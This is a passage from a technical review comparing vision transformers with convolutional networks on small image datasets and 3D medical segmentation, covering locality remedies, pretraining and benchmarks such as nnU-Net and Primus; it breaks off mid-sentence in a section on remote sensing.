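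ConViT also addresses the problem through its initial weights. At the start of training, each head has a different offset and the gate favours position, so nine heads together cover a 3 by 3 neighbourhood, like a convolutional filter. Training can then change the gate and the positional weights wherever distant patches are more useful.

*Locality Guidance for Improving Vision Transformers on Tiny Datasets* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2022) compares the smallest ConViT with the smallest DeiT, both trained under the same conditions. On CIFAR-100, ConViT reached 75.3% and DeiT 65.1%. On Flowers, they reached 57.5% and 50.1%.

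A standard ViT splits any shape that crosses a patch border, so shifted patch tokenisation gives each token pixels from beyond its own patch. In *Vision Transformer for Small-Size Datasets*, Lee, Lee and Song (2021) make four copies of the image, each shifted by half a patch in a different diagonal direction, and stack them with the original as extra channels. They then cut the stack into patches and project each patch to a token. With patches of 8 by 8 pixels, each token covers an area of 16 by 16 pixels that overlaps those of its neighbours.

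Lee and colleagues also sharpen the attention by preventing each token from attending to itself and replacing the fixed divisor $\sqrt{d}$ with a learned one. A smaller divisor widens the gaps between scores, which counteracts attention dilution. On CIFAR-100, most of the improvement came from the shifted patches. Their ViT's accuracy rose from 73.8% to 74.9% with sharper attention alone, 76.3% with shifted patches alone and 76.9% with both.

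*CoSwin* (Khadka, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) adds convolutions alongside the windowed attention in Swin. Each attention layer also arranges the tokens back into a grid, applies two 3 by 3 convolutions, multiplies the result by a single learned number and adds it to the attention output. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 76.7% to 81.6%. Without the learned number it rose only to 79.1%, so the network benefited from being able to adjust how much the convolutions contributed.

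*Bridging the Gap Between Vision Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduces a hybrid called DHVT. It uses a series of convolutions to create its tokens and adds another convolution to the feed-forward network that follows attention in every layer. A baseline DeiT reached 67.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Adding only the convolutional tokens raised this to 73.7%, while changing only the feed-forward network raised it to 79.5%. The feed-forward change also reweights the channels of the class token, so locality may not account for all of that gain. The full design, which also adds tokens that share information between attention heads, reached 80.9%.

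The same experiments show how much a small ViT depends on its positional embeddings. Removing them from the plain DeiT lowered accuracy by 8.9 points, compared with about three points in Dosovitskiy and colleagues' test on ImageNet. Once the network contained both sets of convolutions, removing the embeddings slightly improved accuracy. Convolutions can encode position themselves because the zeros added around the border of the grid mark its edges.

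### Learning from a small CNN

A transformer can also learn a CNN's inductive bias during training, without changing its architecture. In Li and colleagues' locality guidance method, the transformer learns from a small CNN with 0.86 million weights. This CNN is trained on the same small dataset, so the method needs no extra images.

For each training image, the teacher receives a version shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and the transformer receives one of 224 by 224. The method arranges the transformer's tokens from three of its layers into grids, resizes them to match the feature maps from the CNN's three stages, and adjusts the number of channels with a learned projection. The transformer then minimises

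$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \beta \sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{1}{H_i W_i} \left\lVert F^{\text{transformer}}_i - F^{\text{CNN}}_i \right\rVert^2$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $F_i$ are the matched grids, $H_i$ and $W_i$ are their height and width, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the guidance. After training, the CNN is no longer needed.

With guidance from a CNN teacher's feature maps, the small DeiT's accuracy rose from 65.1% to 78.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 50.1% to 68.5% on Flowers. The teacher itself scored 70.4% and 59.8%, so the DeiT can't simply have copied its answers. Learning from the teacher's predicted classes instead of its feature maps gave at most 73.3% on CIFAR-100. Feature-map guidance also reduced the mean attention distance of all six transformers that Li and colleagues tested.

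*Grid-Preserving Knowledge Distillation*, published in August 2026, develops this approach. It learns for each CNN stage how to combine the outputs of all the transformer's layers, instead of matching three fixed layers. An extra module, used only in training, then lets each position in the transformer's grid attend to positions in the CNN's. The same DeiT reached 82.4% on CIFAR-100. The improvement was greatest with little data, and accuracy rose from 31.0% to 67.6% when training used 10,000 of the 50,000 images.

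Not all of this gain comes from the new module. *Grid-Preserving Knowledge Distillation* also varies the strength of the guidance during training, and an earlier method that does this had already reached 82.0% on CIFAR-100. The module made more difference on Chaoyang, a dataset with 4,021 training images of bowel tissue, where it raised accuracy from 83.5% to 86.4%.

One control tested whether the transformer learns spatial structure from its CNN teacher. The experimenters rearranged the positions in the teacher's feature maps in the same way for every image, without changing the values. Accuracy fell from 82.4% to 68.4%, which removed about four fifths of the gain. The positions matter, but the rearrangement also made the task harder, because each token had to reproduce features from a different part of the image. The control may therefore overstate how much of the gain comes from learning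 locality.

### Distance masks from space-filling curves

A space-filling curve visits every patch of a grid once, so it turns the two-dimensional grid into a sequence. Candogan, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves*, use such curves to weaken attention between distant patches. Their method, VIOLIN, leaves the tokens in their usual order. For each curve $c$, it computes a mask with the entries

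$$M_c(i,j) = \gamma_c^{\,|n_c(i) - n_c(j)|}$$

where $n_c(i)$ is the position of patch $i$ along the curve and $\gamma_c$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. It averages the masks of eight curves and multiplies the attention scores by the result before the softmax.

Several curves are necessary because any single curve puts some neighbouring patches many steps apart. For example, a curve might cross a 4 by 4 grid from left to right in the first row, right to left in the second, and so on. The top left patch is seven steps from the patch directly below it, so with $\gamma_c = 0.5$ their mask value is 0.008. A second curve that runs up and down the columns puts them one step apart, with a value of 0.5, so the average of the two masks is 0.25. For opposite corners, which are 12 steps apart on both curves, the average is 0.0002.

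The mask imposes locality only mildly, because it pushes the scores of distant pairs towards zero rather than minus infinity, so distant patches can still receive some attention. If $\gamma_c$ rises to 1, the curve's mask has no effect. Candogan and colleagues report that VIOLIN raised accuracy by up to 7.2% for a transformer trained on CIFAR-100 with single pixels as tokens, and by up to 0.9% on ImageNet. Small models and small datasets seem to benefit most, as one would expect if a larger model or dataset lets the transformer learn the same pattern without the mask.

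### Changing only the training

Santiago Toledo and Martínez changed the training recipe but not the architecture. They trained a ViT with 2.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which each contain 50,000 to 100,000 training images. They set aside a fifth of these images for validation. They tested three additions to the recipe. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. AutoAugment distorts the shapes and colours of images. Label smoothing makes the target labels slightly less certain.

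On CIFAR-100, they tried all eight combinations. The distances below are the mean attention distance of the most local head, converted to patch widths.

| Other additions | Accuracy without CutMix | Accuracy with CutMix | Distance without CutMix | Distance with CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 55.1% | 3.1 | 0.21 |
| Label smoothing | 49.2% | 55.1% | 3.1 | 0.24 |
| AutoAugment | 55.2% | 60.3% | 2.5 | 0.09 |
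| Both | 55.6% | 63.4% | 2.1 | 0.08 |

Only CutMix produced strongly local attention heads. Santiago Toledo and Martínez suggest that CutMix forces the network to recognise an object from part of the image, so early layers learn to rely on nearby information. But AutoAugment alone improved accuracy as much as CutMix alone while leaving attention mostly global, so accuracy can improve without strongly local attention.

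These heads also don't behave much like convolutions, because they mostly pass on each patch's own contents, whereas a 3 by 3 filter combines a patch with its neighbours. Neighbouring patches are at least one patch width apart, so a mean distance of 0.08 means at least 92% of the attention stays on the patch itself. The effect was much weaker on the other datasets. The full recipe reduced the shortest distance from 3.1 to 2.0 patches on CIFAR-10 and from 3.0 to 2.4 on Tiny-ImageNet. Each result comes from a single training run.

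Liu and colleagues add a second training task that needs no extra labels. They pick random pairs of tokens from the last layer's 7 by 7 grid, and a small extra network has to predict how far apart they are vertically and horizontally. For tokens three rows and one column apart, the correct answers are 3/7 and 1/7. To succeed, the transformer has to keep spatial information in its tokens. With this task, Swin's accuracy rose from 53.3% to 66.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 24.1% to 69.4% on Quickdraw. ResNet-50 improved by only 0.1 and 0.2 points, which supports the view that the transformer had been missing spatial information that the CNN already used.

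### How the repaired transformers compare with CNNs

A transformer that improves greatly on a weak baseline may still be less accurate than a CNN. The next table compares the transformers' CIFAR-100 accuracies, in per cent, with those of the best CNN that the same group trained.

| Study | Remedy | Transformer | Before | After | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Predicting distances | Swin | 53.3 | 66.2 | ResNet-50: 72.8 |
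| Li and colleagues | ConViT | DeiT | 65.1 | 75.3 | ResNet-18: 79.0 |
| Li and colleagues | CNN teacher | DeiT | 65.1 | 78.2 | ResNet-18: 79.0 |
| Lee and colleagues | Shifted patches, sharper attention | ViT | 73.8 | 76.9 | ResNet-110: 79.9 |
| Lee and colleagues | Shifted patches, sharper attention | CaiT | 76.9 | 80.3 | ResNet-110: 79.9 |
| Khadka and colleagues | Added convolutions | Swin | 76.7 | 81.6 | ResNet-56: 74.8 |

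Most of the repaired transformers still do worse than the CNN. CaiT, a deeper transformer, narrowly beats ResNet-110 but has more than five times as many weights. However, ResNet-110 uses about 1.6 times as many operations per image as the repaired CaiT and five times as many as the repaired ViT.

CoSwin's lead depends on weak baselines. Khadka and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached only 66.5% on CIFAR-100, while Li and colleagues got 79.0% from a ResNet-18 by training three times as long on enlarged images. Lu and colleagues list five CNNs with 26 to 37 million weights whose published accuracies range from 82.2% to 83.4%, all higher than CoSwin's. Khadka and colleagues don't report how many weights CoSwin has, so it is unclear from their results whether it matches a CNN of the same size.

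Li and colleagues' ResNet-18 is also a rough benchmark for the newer CNN-teacher method, because *Grid-Preserving Knowledge Distillation* follows their training protocol. The DeiT trained with that method beats the ResNet-18 by 3.4 points on CIFAR-100, 1.1 on Flowers and 1.6 on Chaoyang. But the ResNet-18 had no teacher, and having one might have improved it too. The reported gains for CutMix and the space-filling curves are over weaker versions of the same transformers, so they don't show that either remedy closes the gap with CNNs.

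The best evidence that a transformer can match a CNN comes from Lu and colleagues, who trained DHVT and a ResNet-50 of the same size with the same data augmentation. DHVT scored higher on all three datasets: 73.9% to 71.9% on ClipArt, 66.1% to 64.4% on Painting and 68.7% to 67.5% on Sketch. Since DHVT contains convolutions throughout, its success also supports the CNN's assumptions. These ResNet-50 scores are 7 to 11 points above those Liu and colleagues obtained on the same datasets, so the CNN in the earlier comparison could have performed much better.

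Plain transformers can also do much better with a different training recipe. Nguyen and colleagues reached 83.7% on CIFAR-100 with 2 by 2 patches, higher than any CNN result above, whereas Lu and colleagues' small DeiT reached only 65.9% with patches of that size. Much of the reported gap at 50,000 images may therefore come from the training recipe.

It is less clear whether a better recipe would be enough for a few thousand images. On Flowers, which has 2,040 training images, Li and colleagues' CNN-guided DeiT came within a point of ResNet-18, but a DeiT trained without guidance was 19 points behind. Even this dataset is ten times as large as a collection of 200 scans, and flowers usually fill much of the picture, unlike small lesions.

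### What pretraining changes

Most practitioners with a small dataset fine-tune a pretrained network, which means they continue training it on their own images. Liu and colleagues repeated their comparison by fine-tuning networks pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows how many points each transformer scored above (+) or below (−) ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Swin, from scratch | Swin, pretrained | T2T, from scratch | T2T, pretrained |
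|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | −12.4 | +1.4 | −15.2 | +1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | −32.3 | +0.3 | −7.6 | +0.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | −19.5 | +2.8 | −7.6 | +1.9 |
| SVHN | −24.9 | −0.5 | −1.1 | +0.4 |
| ClipArt | −25.7 | −1.7 | −20.2 | −0.6 |
| Infograph | −11.6 | −3.2 | −12.9 | −5.8 |
| Sketch | −48.1 | +4.6 | −28.6 | +4.4 |
| Painting | −17.3 | +6.4 | −19.0 | +5.7 |
| Quickdraw | −47.3 | +3.7 | −1.6 | +2.0 |
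| Real | −1.8 | +5.1 | −1.4 | +4.2 |

The transformers did worse than the CNNs in all 20 comparisons when trained from scratch, but did better in 15 with pretraining. On Flowers, pretraining raised Swin from 34.5% to 98.0% and ResNet-50 from 46.9% to 96.6%, using the same 2,040 images. The rule that CNNs do better on small datasets therefore doesn't hold in general once both start from pretrained weights.

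Li and colleagues' attention measurements suggest why. In a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, early layers attended mostly to nearby patches and later layers attended more widely. In a transformer trained from scratch on a small dataset, every layer attended globally. The pretrained network had learned this local-to-global order from ImageNet, whereas a CNN has it from the start.

The transformers' advantage may come partly from how each network was pretrained. Liu and colleagues used weights released by the transformers' designers, so the networks differed in training recipe as well as architecture. The comparison also included only one CNN. Similarity to ImageNet doesn't clearly predict which network does better. ResNet-50 kept its lead over both transformers on ClipArt and Infograph but lost it on Sketch and Quickdraw, which look just as unlike photographs.

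Pretraining is an option only if suitable weights exist. Liu and colleagues point out that networks pretrained on colour photographs may not fit other inputs, such as three-dimensional point clouds. A company with grids of magnetic and gravity readings could face the same problem. If it has to train from scratch, the results for small datasets apply, and a CNN or a transformer with built-in convolutions is the safer choice.

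Built-in locality can still help a pretrained transformer. Candogan and colleagues added their distance masks to pretrained transformers with 5 million to 632 million weights and fine-tuned them on 19 tasks with 1,000 examples each. Accuracy rose by up to 4.7% on average and up to 8.7% on individual tasks, with the largest gains where the answer depended on spatial relations. A thousand examples were apparently too few for the pretrained transformers to adapt fully to those tasks without the masks.

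## Does distant context improve predictions? Evidence from segmentation

Weakening the attention between distant patches improved those pretrained transformers, which raises the question of what that attention contributes. Segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel, is a good test because distant context can help to classify an ambiguous region. A round grey shape in an abdominal scan might be a kidney or a loop of bowel, and its position relative to the spine and the liver helps to tell which. If global attention uses distant context better than convolution does, the advantage should appear in cases like this.

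### Why medical scans are a good test

Most public datasets of three-dimensional medical images contain tens to hundreds of scans. Researchers usually train networks on them from scratch, because no standard pretrained network exists for such data. The targets are often small. *Primus* (Wald, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports that labels cover about 20% of a typical medical scan but nearly 90% of a typical photograph in a segmentation dataset.

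A whole scan rarely fits into a graphics card's memory, so networks train on random crops, often 128 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) wide, and later label a new scan crop by crop. At typical resolutions, such a crop is 10 to 13 centimetres wide, so "distant" here means several centimetres away in the same crop.

The usual measure of success is the Dice score. If $P$ is the set of voxels that the network assigns to a class and $T$ is the set that truly belongs to it, then

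$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|P \cap T|}{|P| + |T|}$$

usually multiplied by 100. A network that finds half of a tumour and marks nothing else scores 67. Benchmarks average the score over classes, so a small tumour class counts as much as a large organ.

A CNN can also use distant context. The standard CNN for this task is nnU-Net, a U-Net with software that chooses its depth, crop size and voxel spacing for each dataset. For kidney scans, it halves the resolution five times. By the receptive field formula given earlier, its deepest units cover 191 voxels, more than the width of the crop. A transformer therefore gains an advantage from distant context only if it uses that context better than the U-Net does.

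### Transformers against a well-configured U-Net

Many papers have reported that a new transformer beats the U-Net. Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024) argue in *nnU-Net Revisited* that these papers often used a badly configured U-Net, or gave the new network more computing power or extra training data. They trained 19 network configurations on six datasets, each on a single graphics card with 40 GB of memory. They used five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the scans, testing on the rest, and repeating until every scan had been used for testing.

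The table shows Dice scores on three of the datasets. BTCV contains abdominal scans, ACDC contains heart scans, and KiTS contains scans of kidneys with tumours and cysts. ResEnc L is a larger nnU-Net with skip connections inside its encoder, and MedNeXt is a more recent CNN.

| Network | Type | BTCV, 30 scans | ACDC, 200 scans | KiTS, 489 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original nnU-Net | CNN | 83.1 | 91.5 | 86.0 |
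| nnU-Net ResEnc L | CNN | 83.4 | 91.7 | 88.2 |
| MedNeXt L | CNN | 84.7 | 92.7 | 88.3 |
| SwinUNETR | Transformer | 78.9 | 91.3 | 81.3 |
| nnFormer | Transformer | 80.9 | 92.4 | 75.9 |
| CoTr | Transformer | 82.0 | 90.6 | 84.6 |

All three transformers did worse than the original nnU-Net on BTCV and KiTS. They also all contain convolutions: SwinUNETR combines windowed attention with a convolutional decoder, nnFormer uses convolutions to change resolution, and CoTr places its transformer between a convolutional encoder and decoder. CoTr came closest to nnU-Net on these two datasets, and Isensee and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes its performance to its convolutions.

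A shortage of scans doesn't seem to fully explain the gap. nnFormer was 2 points behind nnU-Net on BTCV, which has 30 scans, but 10 points behind on a dataset with 489. The BTCV figures are noisy, because a single network's score varied about as much between folds as the average scores did between networks.

On ACDC, nnFormer beat the original nnU-Net by 0.9 points, but preprocessing can make as large a difference. When Isensee and colleagues resampled the heart scans to 1 mm cubic voxels, instead of using slices 5 mm apart, ResEnc L's score rose from 91.7 to 92.6, slightly above nnFormer's. The exception on ACDC is therefore weak evidence that attention improves segmentation.

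Isensee and colleagues also tested U-Mamba, a U-Net with added Mamba layers, which carry information along a sequence of positions and are an alternative to attention that needs less computation. Its designers had reported that it beat the U-Net. Isensee and colleagues switched off the Mamba layers and kept everything else. In the version with Mamba layers only at the lowest resolution, this changed the score by at most 0.24 points on any of the six datasets. The reported improvement had come from the skip connections in U-Mamba's encoder, which the U-Net in the original comparison lacked.

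A separate benchmark, *From Claims to Evidence* (Mohammadi Kazaj, Baj and colleagues, 2025), also found that the size of the gap depends on the task. It compared 15 networks trained with the same preprocessing, loss function and augmentation. On abdominal CT scans with 13 organs, nnU-Net scored 78, a Swin transformer 60 and UNETR, which has a ViT as its encoder, 47. On the ACDC heart scans, they scored 92, 91 and 89. Each network trained on a single split of the data for 250 epochs, compared with nnU-Net's default of 1,000, so the transformers might have caught up somewhat with longer training.

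These results don't fit well with the idea that attention helps by relating distant parts of the body. Locating 13 organs seems to need wider context than outlining a heart, yet the transformers did much worse on the organs.

### Removing the transformer blocks

Most medical transformers also contain convolutions, so their scores alone don't show what attention contributes. Wald and colleagues examined nine of the most cited designs, with more than 24,000 citations in total. They first divided the number of weights outside each design's transformer blocks by the 30 million in a standard U-Net. SwinUNETR's ratio was 1.91, so its convolutions alone have almost as many weights as two U-Nets. CoTr's ratio was 1.08. TransUNet has 80% of its weights in transformer blocks, but it is so large that its ratio was still 0.70.

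They then replaced every transformer block with an identity function, which passes its input on unchanged, and trained the reduced networks from scratch. Six of the nine lost less than 3% of their performance, and four of these six (TransFuse, TransUNet, TransBTS and CoTr) improved. The other three, UNETR, nnFormer and SwinUNet, clearly needed their transformer blocks and were among the least accurate of the nine.

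The reduced networks were trained from scratch, so their convolutions could learn to do whatever the transformer blocks had done. The experiment therefore shows that these networks can do without attention, but not that attention does nothing when it is present. Wald and colleagues also compared the internal representations of the full and reduced networks. In TransBTS, UTNet and TransFuse, the representations stayed almost the same even at the layers where the transformer blocks had been, so attention probably did very little in these three networks.

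### Would more scans help?

If transformers struggle mainly because they lack training examples, as is usually argued, more scans should make the transformer blocks more useful. Wald and colleagues tested this by training all nine designs, with and without their transformer blocks, on between 1% and 100% of 1,000 CT scans. They then measured how well each network outlined 13 abdominal organs in 251 other scans.

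The advantage of transformer blocks grew with the number of training scans in four of the nine designs (UNETR, SwinUNETR, SwinUNet and TransFuse) but not in the other five. Only CoTr beat the standard U-Net, and only on the largest training sets. Wald and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the networks' design or training, not the number of scans.

The four designs that improved fit the usual explanation. UNETR and SwinUNet are also among the designs with the fewest convolutional weights, so their transformer blocks had the most to learn. In a hybrid that contains a complete U-Net, the convolutions can solve most of the task early in training, which leaves the attention layers little error to correct, even with more scans.

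A thousand scans is also far fewer than the millions of photographs that Dosovitskiy and colleagues' ViT needed to overtake a ResNet. Each scan provides many crops, but crops from the same patient resemble one another. The test therefore can't rule out that the nine designs would improve with 100,000 scans, but it suggests that a hospital with 200 scans wouldn't solve the problem by collecting 800 more.

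### Finer tokens and relative positions

Changing the transformer while keeping the scans the same gives better evidence that design matters. Wald and colleagues started from a plain ViT with a small decoder and improved it step by step on four datasets: hearts, abdominal organs, kidney tumours and liver tumours. The table shows the average Dice score on one fold after each step.

| Design | Average Dice |
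|---|---|
| Tokens of 16 × 16 × 16 voxels, learned positional embeddings | 77.0 |
| Tokens of 8 × 8 × 8 voxels | 79.4 |
| Rotary position encoding added | 87.3 |
| Newer feed-forward blocks, regularisation and stabilising layers | 87.9 |
| Tokens built by a short series of convolutions | 88.9 |

On the same fold, the original nnU-Net scored 87.5 and ResEnc L 88.7. Wald and colleagues call the fourth design Primus and the fifth PrimusV2.

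Tokens of 16 × 16 × 16 voxels lose detail. A 16 by 16 patch of a photograph fits into a token without compression, but a cube of the same width contains 4,096 voxels, which the medium-sized Primus would have to compress into 864 numbers. A cube eight voxels wide contains only 512 voxels, but halving the width gives eight times as many tokens.

The largest improvement, 8 points, came from rotary position encoding. Before computing the attention scores, this method rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its token's position. If $R_a$ is the rotation for position $a$, the score between a query $q$ at $a$ and a key $k$ at $b$ is

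$$(R_a q) \cdot (R_b k) = q \cdot R_{b-a}\,k$$

The score depends on the positions only through the offset $b-a$, so a head can learn to attend to, say, whatever lies 3 cm to the left, and apply this anywhere in the crop. This helps because networks train on random crops, and a kidney may be in the top corner of one crop and the centre of the next. With learned embeddings, the network has to learn the same relation separately for many pairs of positions. Rotary encoding thus gives attention part of the ability to reuse relations across positions that a CNN gets from weight sharing, while training determines which distances the heads attend to.

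Wald and colleagues also tested the two encodings separately in a late version of Primus. The average score was 53.1 with no position information, 77.1 with learned embeddings, 87.8 with rotary encoding and 87.9 with both. Some of this difference comes from unstable training. When they lowered the learning rate, the score with learned embeddings rose from 59.2 to 73.1 on the kidney data, but rotary encoding still scored 87.1 at that rate. Removing all position information lowered the average score by 35 points, compared with about three points for Dosovitskiy and colleagues' ViT on ImageNet.

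The last step replaces the single projection that creates each token with three stages of convolutions. Each stage halves the resolution, and the filters overlap, so a token also contains information from neighbouring cubes. The overlap seems to matter less than the stages, since a version with three stages but no overlap scored 88.6, compared with 87.9 for the single projection and 88.9 for the stages with overlap.

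These convolutions also make the model less dependent on its transformer. Replacing the transformer with an identity function cut Primus's score to 19.8, because the model then labelled each 8 × 8 × 8 cube without information from the others. The same change cut PrimusV2's score only to 84.0. A version with more convolutions scored 89.1 with its transformer and 87.5 without it, a difference of 1.6 points. Wald and colleagues chose the smaller set of convolutions for PrimusV2 partly because they wanted the transformer to contribute measurably.

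For the final comparison they used the remaining folds of the four datasets and five datasets that had played no part in the design.

| Network | Weights, millions | Average Dice, nine datasets | Head and neck organs, 50 scans | Brain metastases, 105 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original nnU-Net | 31 | 80.7 | 90.3 | 66.5 |
| nnU-Net ResEnc L | 102 | 81.5 | 90.3 | 64.0 |
| MedNeXt L | 62 | 81.7 | 89.9 | 65.9 |
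| UNETR | 93 | 70.7 | 86.7 | 49.9 |
| Primus, medium | 147 | 79.1 | 88.3 | 57.6 |
| PrimusV2, small | 25 | 81.2 | 88.7 | 66.2 |
| PrimusV2, medium | 147 | 81.4 | 88.3 | 66.4 |

PrimusV2 came within 0.3 points of the best CNN on average. Its small version did almost as well with fewer weights than the original nnU-Net. UNETR, the older design most similar to Primus, trained on the same scans but scored about 11 points below PrimusV2, a far larger gap than those between the CNNs.

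This complicates the usual account but doesn't refute it. A transformer can match CNNs on a few hundred scans without pretraining, so the large gaps in earlier comparisons didn't come from the number of scans alone. But the two most helpful changes after finer tokens, position encoding that treats all places alike and convolutions that build the tokens, bring the transformer closer to a CNN's assumptions. On the smallest collection, with 50 scans, all three CNNs still beat every version of PrimusV2, and the small PrimusV2 beat the medium one. Too few examples would explain both results.

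### Separating context from resolution

Primus did badly on brain metastases, which are tumours that have spread from elsewhere in the body. Their median volume is commonly below 0.05 cubic centimetres, or about 57 voxels at the resolution of these scans. A tumour of that size fills about a ninth of an 8 × 8 × 8 voxel token. If the projection that creates the token doesn't preserve the tumour, attention can't recover it. PrimusV2's convolutions raised the score by almost 9 points.

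To separate the effect of context from that of resolution, Wald and colleagues halved each side of the crop, reducing its volume to an eighth. They trained one version with the usual tokens, eight voxels wide, and another with tokens four voxels wide. The second version has as many tokens as the original, but they cover a smaller region in finer detail. They also trained ResEnc L on the smaller crops. The table gives Dice scores from one fold.

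| Target | Primus, full crop, 8-voxel tokens | Primus, half crop, 8-voxel tokens | Primus, half crop, 4-voxel tokens | ResEnc L, full crop | ResEnc L, half crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs | 88.1 | 83.8 | 87.3 | 89.7 | 88.6 |
| Kidneys, tumours and cysts | 88.3 | 81.2 | 83.7 | 89.2 | 87.0 |
| Liver and tumours | 82.4 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 82.9 | 79.7 |
| Heart | 92.9 | 92.8 | 93.2 | 93.1 | 93.6 |
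| Stroke lesions | 61.4 | 54.3 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 63.6 |
| Brain metastases | 57.6 | 64.0 | 69.7 | 71.0 | 72.5 |

Distant context helped the networks segment organs and tumours in the abdomen. Both networks lost accuracy on the smaller crops, and finer tokens recovered only part of Primus's loss. With small crops and fine tokens, Primus missed about as many kidney voxels per scan as before (8,466 compared with 8,360), but it wrongly marked 29,016 voxels as kidney instead of 13,645, presumably because the crops showed too little of the abdomen to locate the tissue.

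For brain metastases, the smaller crop improved the score and finer tokens improved it further. Blood vessels are as bright as metastases in these scans, but they are long and winding rather than compact, so a network can tell the two apart from the few millimetres around them. The signal is small and clustered, and the CNN was best at finding it with either crop.

The effect of context is unclear for the stroke lesions, where ResEnc L gained a point on smaller crops and the original nnU-Net lost eight. Primus's scores in the table come from an early version with an error in its position encoding, which affected every dataset except the liver scans. The error was the same for all crop and token sizes, so comparisons between them should still hold, but Primus's absolute scores may be slightly off.

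The smaller crop reduced ResEnc L's accuracy less than Primus's on all three abdominal datasets, and ResEnc L was also more accurate on the full crops. Distant context was therefore useful in the abdomen, but a CNN could use it at least as well. A transformer might do better with both the full crop and fine tokens, but this would require eight times as many tokens and 64 times as much computation for attention. Wald and colleagues tried to avoid the extra computation by hiding about seven eighths of the tokens during training, but the score on abdominal organs fell by 3 points.

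### Distance, resolution or balanced labels?

Models with attention have performed well on some tasks with small or sparse data. In each case, the gain could come from using more distant context, from using finer detail, or from something unrelated to the architecture.

Amidi, RahnamaiKordasiabi and colleagues (2026), in *ε-SegFormer*, trained a transformer from scratch on single labelled pixels. The task is to identify the nucleus, mitochondria and insulin granules in electron microscope images of insulin-producing mouse cells. The training set has 10,029 labelled pixels, spread over 2,611 slices of three cells that contain about 670 million voxels. The test is a slice of a fourth cell.

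For each labelled pixel, the network receives three square views centred on it, 85, 340 and 680 pixels wide. All three have the same number of samples, so the wider views are coarser. Each becomes a grid of 17 by 17 tokens, and rotary encoding places all 867 tokens in one coordinate system. During training, the network never receives the token that contains the labelled pixel, so it has to infer the class from the surroundings and can't memorise the grey values at that spot.

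The transformer scored 0.91 on a Dice scale from 0 to 1. ε-Seg, a convolutional method trained on the same pixels, scored 0.78, and a U-Net trained on all 670 million voxels scored 0.93. The transformer's score is impressive given so few labels, but distant context explains only part of the result.

Removing the two wider views lowered the score before post-processing from 0.890 to 0.855. The wider views account for about 0.036 of the 0.13 lead over ε-Seg, and possibly less, because removing them also removed two thirds of the tokens. Doubling the width of the widest view made no clear difference. Hiding the central token added 0.008. In separate runs, augmentation added 0.077, more than any other change.

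Balanced labels explain some of the difference between the transformer and the U-Net. Mitochondria fill 7% of the cells but received about a quarter of the sparse labels. The transformer beat the fully supervised U-Net on mitochondria, by 0.92 to 0.87. It lost on granules, by 0.81 to 0.90, where the share of the labels was close to the share of the cells. Balance can't explain the transformer's lead over ε-Seg, which had the same labels but scored only 0.69 on mitochondria. Amidi and colleagues attribute the result to balance combined with sufficient context. Isolating the role of attention would require a CNN with the same three views and augmentation. CNNs with several views of different widths have existed for years, but this comparison doesn't include one.

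The evaluation is also narrow. Amidi and colleagues chose the final configuration on the test slice, although 17 further slices of the same cell averaged 0.90. They haven't tested a second unseen cell.

Keratoconus is a disease in which the cornea thins and bulges. Its earliest stage causes faint irregularities scattered across the cornea, so the signal is sparse but not clustered. *Hierarchical Attention for Sparse Volumetric Anomaly Detection in Subclinical Keratoconus* (Kandakji, Woof and Pontikos, 2025) compared 16 networks on 1,456 eye scans from 430 patients. The networks predict one probability per scan instead of a segmentation, but the task tests the same ability to combine distant evidence.

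The table shows the best three-dimensional network of each kind, all trained from scratch. AUROC is the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one. Sensitivity is the share of early cases the network detects.

| Network | Attention | AUROC | Sensitivity for early disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| ViT-L | Global | 0.82 | 0.70 |
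| Swin-L | Windowed | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The AUROC figures are accurate to within about 0.03, so Swin's lead is probably real. The sensitivities could be off by 0.10 to 0.14 in either direction, because only about 15% of the 244 test scans were early cases.

Kandakji and colleagues explain the result by spatial scale. In their view, the CNN uses too small a region and the ViT spreads its attention over irrelevant regions, while Swin's windows and gradual merging suit irregularities of intermediate size. They measured which voxels noticeably influenced each prediction. These voxels reached a radius of about 13 in ResNet-50, 18 in ViT-L and 26 in Swin-L.

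Resolution is an equally plausible explanation. Swin's tokens cover 4 × 4 × 4 voxels and the ViT's cover 4 × 16 × 16, so each ViT token summarises 16 times as many voxels. Primus improved with finer tokens, and the ViT might have too. Swin also beat the other two at predicting patients' age and sex from healthy eyes, which suggests its advantage is general rather than specific to faint, scattered disease. Kandakji and colleagues note that they didn't test CNNs with large filters. If such a CNN matched Swin, a wider receptive field would explain the result without attention. The study therefore shows that global attention gave no advantage in AUROC over a CNN on about 1,000 training scans, but it doesn't show why windowed attention did better.

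*Pixel-Level Transformers in Remote Sensing* (Ligensa, Pauls and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of distance more directly. The task is to predict the height of the forest canopy from satellite images whose pixels are 10 metres wide. The training labels come from a laser on the International Space Station, which measures spots about 25 metres across along tracks 600 metres apart. The labels are therefore sparse, but the dataset, with about 395,000 images of 256 by 256 pixels, isn't small.

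At this resolution, neighbouring pixels can show a stream, a path and a tall tree. Ligensa and colleagues trained networks with patches 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide, and the error fell as the patches became smaller. The effect was weaker when the tokens were longer vectors, which fits the idea that large patches lose information through compression. It was stronger on accurate aircraft measurements than on the noisy satellite labels, because label noise favours blurred predictions.

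With single pixels as tokens, an image has 65,536 tokens, and ordinary attention would need a table of 4.3 billion weights per head. The best network avoids this by changing the order of the computation:

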